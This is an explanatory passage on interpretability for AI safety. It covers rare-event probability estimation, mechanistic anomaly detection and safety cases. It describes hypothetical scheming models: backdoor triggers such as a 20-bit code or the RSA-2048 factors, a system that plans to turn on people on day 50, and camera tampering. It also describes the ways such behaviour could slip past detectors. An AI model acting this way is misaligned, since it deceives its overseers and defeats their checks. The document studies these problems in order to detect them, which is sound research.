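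The explanation that the original circuit's bottom half negates the top half gate by gate satisfies nearly all the criteria. It agrees with every swap, survives scrubbing, supports a short proof and leaves no surprise. Only the description length of the outputs favours a different explanation, "always TRUE", because that is enough to describe what the circuit outputs.

Causal abstraction and surprise accounting also differ in whether they require an explanation of why the two halves are opposites. Suppose we replaced the bottom half with a stored table of 256 values, each the opposite of A. The parallel model would still agree with the circuit on every swap, because it specifies what the bottom half computes, not how. Under surprise accounting, however, checking the table against the top half would take 256 observations, none of which follows from the others. The final OR gate would bring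 the total to 257 bits, more than with no explanation at all. The match would remain a coincidence until someone found out how the table had been filled.

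## Whether explaining the loss is enough for safety

An explanation can account for nearly all of a language model's average loss and still omit the behaviour that matters most for safety. Suppose that removing the information in part of a model raises its loss by 5 nats. (A nat is the unit of loss that comes from using natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.) An explanation that recovers 99% of the loss leaves 0.05 nats unaccounted for. Suppose also that the model does something dangerous on one input in a million, and that leaving this behaviour out of the explanation costs at most 10 nats each time it occurs. The effect on the average loss is then at most

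10 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.00001 nats

The missing 0.05 nats could hide 5,000 behaviours of this kind.

Raising the threshold to 99.999% would still allow five instances of the dangerous behaviour. Ruling out a single instance would require recovering more than 99.9998% of the loss, and the 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4 recovered 98.2%. If the behaviour never occurs in the data used to measure the loss, it doesn't affect the average, so even a perfect score is no evidence that the model lacks it.

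Interchange intervention accuracy has the same limitation, and so does a proven bound on average accuracy. A proof that a network is right at least 95% of the time allows for mistakes on up to one input in twenty. Even a one-in-a-million input would come up about 100 times a day in a service that handles 100 million requests a day.

### When explaining common cases covers rare ones

A good explanation may still cover the rare cases that the arithmetic shows it could omit. Jacob Hilton of ARC argues that the best explanation of a common regularity often accounts for the rare cases too, as it did for the always-TRUE circuit. Similarly, if a network adds numbers with a general algorithm, an account of that algorithm covers untested sums.

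Hilton also suggests refitting an explanation to the tail (the rare and extreme cases). Researchers would first look for the best explanation of the model's overall loss, then adjust it with an objective that emphasises the rare behaviour, much as developers fine-tune a general model for a particular task. The only extra work would be explaining the rare behaviour to someone who already understands the rest.

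This works less well if the model learned the rare behaviour separately. Suppose a network responds safely unless the prompt contains a certain 20-bit code, and a small group of neurons only checks for that code. A random 20-bit string has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of matching it, or about one in a million. Someone could explain everything else about the network without coming across these neurons. Refitting could lead to them, but only if we can specify the dangerous output well enough to ask what would cause it.

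The criteria treat these neurons differently. If we remove them and test the network on 10,000 random prompts, there is about a 99% chance that no prompt contains the code, in which case the neurons look useless. A heuristic argument that has to cover every part of the network would include the code check. If we assume that each bit matches half the time, independently of the others, the argument gives the correct probability of a full match, 2⁻²⁰, even if no one has seen the code. But a method that drops small terms to save computation could drop this term too.

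### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Low probability estimation is the task of estimating how often a model does something too rare to find by sampling. Let U be the model, D a distribution of inputs, and C a catastrophe detector, a program that outputs 1 if the model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The quantity to estimate is

p = Pₓ∼D [ C(U(x)) = 1 ]

David Matolcsi describes the difficulty in a post called *Low probability estimation*. Suppose we can do 10,000 runs. If *p* is 1 in 100,000, there is a 90% chance that we see no catastrophes, in which case the result looks the same as it would if *p* were 1 in a trillion. If N independent runs produce no failures, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/N, which is about 1 in 3,300 for 10,000 runs.

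ARC gives an example of how understanding a model's structure could help. Suppose we discover that the detector outputs 1 only when three separate conditions hold, that they are independent, and that each has a probability of one in a million. Then

p = 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

To find even one failure by sampling, we would need about 10¹⁸ runs. Estimating the three conditions separately takes only a few million samples.

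A few million samples give a rough estimate. With one million samples for a condition, we would expect to see it once and have a 37% chance of not seeing it at all. Reducing the typical error to 10% would take about 100 million samples per condition. The total would still be billions of times smaller than 10¹⁸.

The estimate depends on the conditions being independent, which a few million samples can't confirm. If the third condition always holds when the other two do, the probability of failure is 10⁻¹², a million times higher than our estimate, but we would still be very unlikely to see a failure in the samples. Evidence for independence has to come from the structure of the model and its inputs.

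### From small transformers to frontier models

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton set up this problem for language models in 2024. They tried to estimate how often small transformers would produce a particular rare output, and compared ordinary sampling with two other approaches.

The more successful approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution Q that makes the event more common, and then corrects for having done so:

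estimate of p = (1/N) Σ C(U(xᵢ)) · D(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ), with each xᵢ drawn from Q

Suppose failure has a probability of one in a million under D and one half under Q, and Q makes every failing input 500,000 times as likely. Of 1,000 samples from Q, about 500 are failures. Each counts as 1/500,000 of a failure, so they add up to 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 gives one in a million. But if Q almost never produces some kind of failure, the estimate will usually be too low, and the samples won't show it.

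The other approach came closer to a heuristic argument. It split the model's final activation vector into two parts, assumed they were independent, and recombined parts from different samples. 10,000 samples then give 100 million combinations, some of which may produce the rare output even if no sample did. The approach did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. Matolcsi, who liked the paper, calls it a negative result for ARC's methods. ARC then turned to networks with random weights, where it has estimated the probabilities of rare outputs much more accurately than sampling can.

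Other researchers have since moved to larger models, mostly by improving the sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) fixes the query and estimates how often the model's random choice of words leads to a harmful answer. For some queries, harmful answers appear only after 10,000 or more samples, so a test that samples each prompt once would almost certainly miss them. The paper uses importance sampling, drawing its samples from a second model that is more likely to produce harmful answers.

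Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model without needing a second one. They generate many partial answers and periodically shift sampling towards those that seem more likely to end in the rare event. In tests on safety-related tasks with small and large models, this was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling.

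Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) work without access to a model's internals in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They score each response for severity and concentrate on progressively more severe behaviour. Methods of this kind turn one very small probability into a product of larger ones, each of which is easy to estimate. If one response in ten passes the first level of severity, one in ten of those passes the next, and so on, six levels give a probability of one in a million.

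Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, along with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With as few as 200 evaluations, they induced severe overuse of computing resources and estimated its probability. These probabilities are for a distribution of prompts that the researchers constructed with the help of another language model, so they are useful for comparing models but are not the rates ordinary users would encounter.

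*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) returns to Wu and Hilton's setting and searches among the activations of trained transformers. It describes its method as diagnostic, since estimating the probability of the dangerous region does not reduce that probability.

Most of these methods need no explanation of the network, which weakens the case that only an explanation can improve on ordinary sampling. However, methods that proceed in stages need signs of partial progress, such as a rising severity score or a half-finished answer that looks promising. A network that checks for a 20-bit code may give no such signs, because it may behave exactly the same with 19 correct bits as with none. Knowing the network's structure should help most in cases like this, although nobody has yet demonstrated it on a large trained model.

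### Which inputs the probability refers to

Matolcsi doubts that a structural estimate could give the true rate of failure among real users. Suppose an explanation shows that a model misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and that each of these three properties appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three appear together in about 8 prompts in a trillion. If they always occur together, they appear in 2 prompts in 10,000, which is 25 million times as often. The correlation depends on what people write, so nobody can deduce it from the model's weights.

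ARC's answer was that an estimate needs to reflect only what the model has learned. If the model has learned how these properties are related, the explanation should capture that relationship, but otherwise it doesn't have to. Matolcsi finds this reasonable but points out that a model probably hasn't learned how often prompts will trigger its own odd failures, so the estimates would be of little use for predicting them.

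Matolcsi also worked at ARC for over a year without being able to define what it means for a model to "know" a probability. A model that is waiting for a signal to misbehave might estimate how likely that signal is, and we would like to extract its estimate. That would mean reading one belief out of the model while it plans, and he doesn't see how following probabilities through a distribution of inputs would help.

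Developers can also use these estimates as a training signal. An adversary searches for distributions of inputs on which the estimated probability of catastrophe is high, and developers train the model to lower that estimate. The adversary never has to find an input that causes a catastrophe. Matolcsi thinks this is promising, even with much simpler tools than ARC has in mind, but he expects distributions of realistic inputs to be hard to describe. Training against a flawed estimate could lower the estimate without lowering the risk.

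The hardest case is a trigger that no adversary could produce. In Paul Christiano's example, a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. The model can check proposed factors by multiplying them, but people can't produce the right ones in advance. Any distribution they write down gives those factors an extremely small probability. Even a perfect estimate of that probability would be too small for training to respond to it much. ARC acknowledged this problem, and Hilton named it among the objections that worried him most.

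An intervention might work better than a probability here. Researchers could overwrite the result of the network's factorisation check with "correct" and observe what the model does, without knowing the factors. But they would first have to find the part of the network that does the check, and interventions can also produce alarming behaviour by putting a network into states that no input causes.

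### Whether an output has its usual cause

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to determine whether a model produced a single output for the same reason that it produced similar outputs in the past. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces it with the example of a diamond in a vault. A machine-learning system predicts what the security cameras will show. When it predicts that they will show the diamond, we want to know whether that prediction is based on the diamond staying in the vault or on someone tampering with the cameras so that the diamond seems to be there.

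| Diamond in vault | Cameras tampered with | Cameras show a diamond | Usual reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | No | Not needed: the picture reveals the theft |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear: either cause would be enough |

The camera pictures are the same in the first and third rows. If the training data contain only the first row, then "the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there" explains all the data. Theft with tampering also gives the expected picture, but this explanation no longer accounts for the picture. A detector would compare the model's activations with the explanation and flag the mismatch.

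*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) states the problem more exactly. A defender has a trained network, without knowing how it was trained, and a trusted set of examples on which it behaves normally. For each new input, the defender must decide whether the output comes from mechanisms the network uses on the trusted set.

The method proposed there uses influence functions, which estimate how a small change in the weight given to one training example would affect the model's result on another. If two examples depend on the same parameters in the same way, they should influence each other strongly. Influence can therefore be used to measure how much two examples share a mechanism without anyone having to describe it.

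### New situations and false alarms

Mark Xu of ARC discussed some of the difficulties in a 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. Suppose an AI system checks the date every day and plans to turn against people on day 50. Its developers train it only on days 1 to 40, so it always behaves well. An explanation of that good behaviour would have to include the fact that the check "is it before day 50?" always returns true. On day 50 the check returns false, so the explanation no longer applies, and a detector can raise an alarm without having to predict what the system will do.

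But a harmless system trained in 2023 would also encounter a new date in 2024. A detector that flags every quantity that was constant in training and then changes would flag the date in this system too.

Xu therefore treats inputs from the training distribution separately from new kinds of input. For inputs from the training distribution, he thinks it is safe to flag any event that is absent from the trusted examples. If an event doesn't appear in a million trusted examples, it probably occurs no more than about once in a million inputs, so false alarms should be about that rare.

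The argument is sound for any one kind of event, but there may be a great many kinds. Suppose 10,000 harmless kinds of event each occur once in a million inputs. About 37% of them would be missing from a trusted set of a million examples, and about 1 in 270 later inputs would contain one of these missing kinds and cause the detector to raise a false alarm.

Xu answered that a new event needn't involve a new mechanism. A network that adds larger numbers than it has seen before may use the same algorithm as always. An AI journalist may report on an unprecedented coup the same way it reports on anything else, but if it started inventing the news, it would be using a new mechanism. Filan replied that the reasoning might count as the same only if we describe it very generally, and that at this level of generality, "wait until you can take over, then do it" may also be the same reasoning every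 day.

In his 2025 post *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi develops this into a dilemma. Suppose a robber attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, and the AI defends the diamond with its own swarm. A definition of "the usual reason" that is narrow enough to exclude camera tampering may also exclude this defence. Matolcsi expects such a definition to cause false alarms even when a robber brings an unfamiliar drill. A broad definition may include betrayal, because a scheming model's good behaviour in training and its later betrayal have the same reason, which is to gain power.

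ARC tried to simplify the problem by supposing that we have a trusted slow model and an untrusted fast one. An anomaly is then clearly defined as any case where the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give. The detector still has to find such cases without running the slow model. ARC's rough idea was to match parts of the two models that play the same role.

Matolcsi gives chess as a counterexample. The slow model could work through every possible line of play, while the fast one is a neural network that recognises good moves. They often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the network's activations to steps of the exhaustive search. Models that look things up online add another difficulty, because the explanation for why they agree would depend on what is on the internet.

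### Half-finished tampering

ARC also proposed a way to tell tampering from harmless novelty. If we delete half the actions of an AI that honestly protects the diamond, the robber may succeed, but all the cameras will show the same empty vault. If the AI instead tampers with two cameras, deleting half its actions may leave one showing a diamond and the other an empty vault. A prediction that becomes inconsistent when we remove some of the actions would be a sign of tampering.

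Matolcsi likes the idea but raises several problems:

- A plan with 40 actions has about a trillion subsets. This worries him least, because an efficient search might not need to try them all.
- The AI could hire people to tamper with the cameras. Half of that plan may simply fail, without leaving an inconsistent picture.
- A robber might tamper with the cameras while the AI defends them. Deleting half of the AI's defence would then leave some cameras exposed, and the honest AI would look guilty.
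- The method doesn't have much to do with explanations. One could delete parts of a plan, or add noise to a model's activations, without knowing how the model works.

ARC hoped to solve the second problem by deleting parts of the explanation of why a plan works, instead of parts of the plan. Matolcsi never understood how this would work. An honest plan also depends on facts such as the constancy of gravity, and it is hard to know what picture to expect after deleting gravity from the explanation.

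By 2026, ARC had put mechanistic anomaly detection mostly on hold. Michael Winer writes that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for one, though some of his colleagues remain optimistic. He thinks that if it worked, it would solve both deceptive alignment, where a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, and reward hacking, where a model scores well in ways its developers didn't intend.

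### How detectors have performed

Detectors can be useful without a complete theory. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) studied models with a deliberate quirk, which answer correctly in one context and make systematic errors in another. They used the models' internal features to try to flag examples from a test environment that differed substantially from the training environment.

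Some detectors separated normal from anomalous examples very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the detectors may be effective when little is at stake, but that high-stakes use would probably require better detectors and better ways of evaluating them. This inconsistency is a serious problem for safety, because someone looking for an unknown failure can't choose a detector by checking which one finds it.

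Part of the difficulty may be the choice of internal features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that anomaly detection mainly requires a reliable way to divide a network into mechanisms. Sparse autoencoders show which features are active on an input, but the network's weights implement the mechanisms, and two different mechanisms might activate the same feature. In the vault example, a feature for "the cameras show a diamond" would be active in both the honest case and the tampering case.

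A detector based on parameter decomposition could flag an unusual combination of weight pieces even if nobody knew what the pieces did. This would first require decompositions that are more robust to an adversary than the largest one published so far.

### How complete an explanation has to be

One response is that safety requires a stricter standard than explaining the average loss. An explanation would have to cover rare inputs, apply to new ones and identify causes. Christiano takes roughly this position. He wants an exhaustive and fine-grained account of what a model has learned, because a less detailed one could miss a mechanism that makes the model behave well only when it classifies its situation as training.

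Winer also requires the account to divide the model into pieces that are individually simple and unable to coordinate. Checking neurons one at a time would not establish that a model is honest, because a single neuron is too simple to deceive anyone and deception would depend on how neurons work together. One approach is to write an estimate as a sum of terms that we have no reason to think are correlated.

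Others would accept an explanation of only the property that matters. ARC has considered treating the model and a catastrophe detector as one network, then explaining why that network rarely outputs 1. Much of the information stored in the model, such as who was president in 2008, might then need no explanation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* similarly suggests that detecting anomalies may not require a deep description of what each mechanism does.

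The narrower standard may save less work than it seems to. To show that a model has no dangerous mechanism, we have to say something about every part that could cause the danger, including parts that were inactive in all our tests. In the network with the 20-bit code, a full account of how the model normally refuses dangerous requests would not show whether something else can override the refusal. Matolcsi also reports that ARC had no concrete plan for tracing the detector's output back to the relevant parts of the model.

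A more radical proposal is to give up on completeness and judge interpretability by its results. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind recommended what they called a pragmatic approach, which is to choose tasks that stand in for real safety problems, try the simplest method first, and measure whether using a model's internals gives better results than methods that don't use them. On this view, a direction in activation space that reliably changes the relevant behaviour can be more valuable than a detailed circuit that nobody can use.

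Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, replied within days and defended the ambitious goal of understanding networks fully. He argued that someone who understands a model can tell whether a fix has removed the cause of a problem or only a symptom. He also thought the smaller and more faithful circuits researchers had recently found were signs of progress.

Sparse autoencoder features often did no better than simpler methods in the studies that Peng and colleagues reviewed. On this point, the evidence so far supports the pragmatic side. Hilton similarly considers mechanistic interpretability in general largely unproven, and he thinks the same of most approaches to alignment, including ARC's. He hopes that a more mathematical account of explanation will do better.

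But a score on a task is also an average, so a method that finds 99% of the problems in a test set may miss the kind that matters, just as an explanation that recovers 99% of the loss may. A better test would be to plant rare failures in a model and ask researchers to find them without telling them what to look for. Tests on quirky models are a simple version of this. The planted failures may still be easier to find than those that arise in training, so success would be encouraging but wouldn't replace the stricter standard.

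### What a safety case could use

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Evidence from sampling fits easily into such an argument. If 3 million independent runs on realistic inputs produce no catastrophe, we can be 95% confident that the catastrophe rate on such inputs is below about one in a million. Nobody has a comparable way to turn a percentage of loss recovered, or an interchange intervention accuracy, into an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.

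Researchers cannot yet produce useful proofs about whole large models, and a mechanistic estimate would come without a guarantee. They could check the estimate against sampling for failures that occur once in a thousand runs, but a method that works for those might still fail on a separately learned trigger. Matolcsi distinguishes estimates reliable enough to cite in a safety case from those that serve only as a number to reduce in training. Estimates could be valuable in training well before they are reliable enough for a safety case, though he thinks a worst-case guarantee would eventually need accurate probabilities.

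Developers have used interpretability more modestly, as supporting evidence. For its September 2025 system card on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic looked for internal representations connected with the model's awareness that it was being tested, suppressed them, and measured how much more often the model misbehaved. The result bears directly on the safety question of whether the model's good behaviour depends on believing it is being tested, and getting it didn't require explaining most of the model's computation.

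Such an experiment can reveal a problem, but finding none is weaker evidence that there is no problem, because the researchers may have suppressed the wrong representations or only some of them. A developer who wanted to rely on a negative result could first show that the same method detects models trained to behave well only when tested. That would set a standard for the method's sensitivity to this kind of failure, but it would be little evidence that the method detects failures nobody had thought to train into a model.
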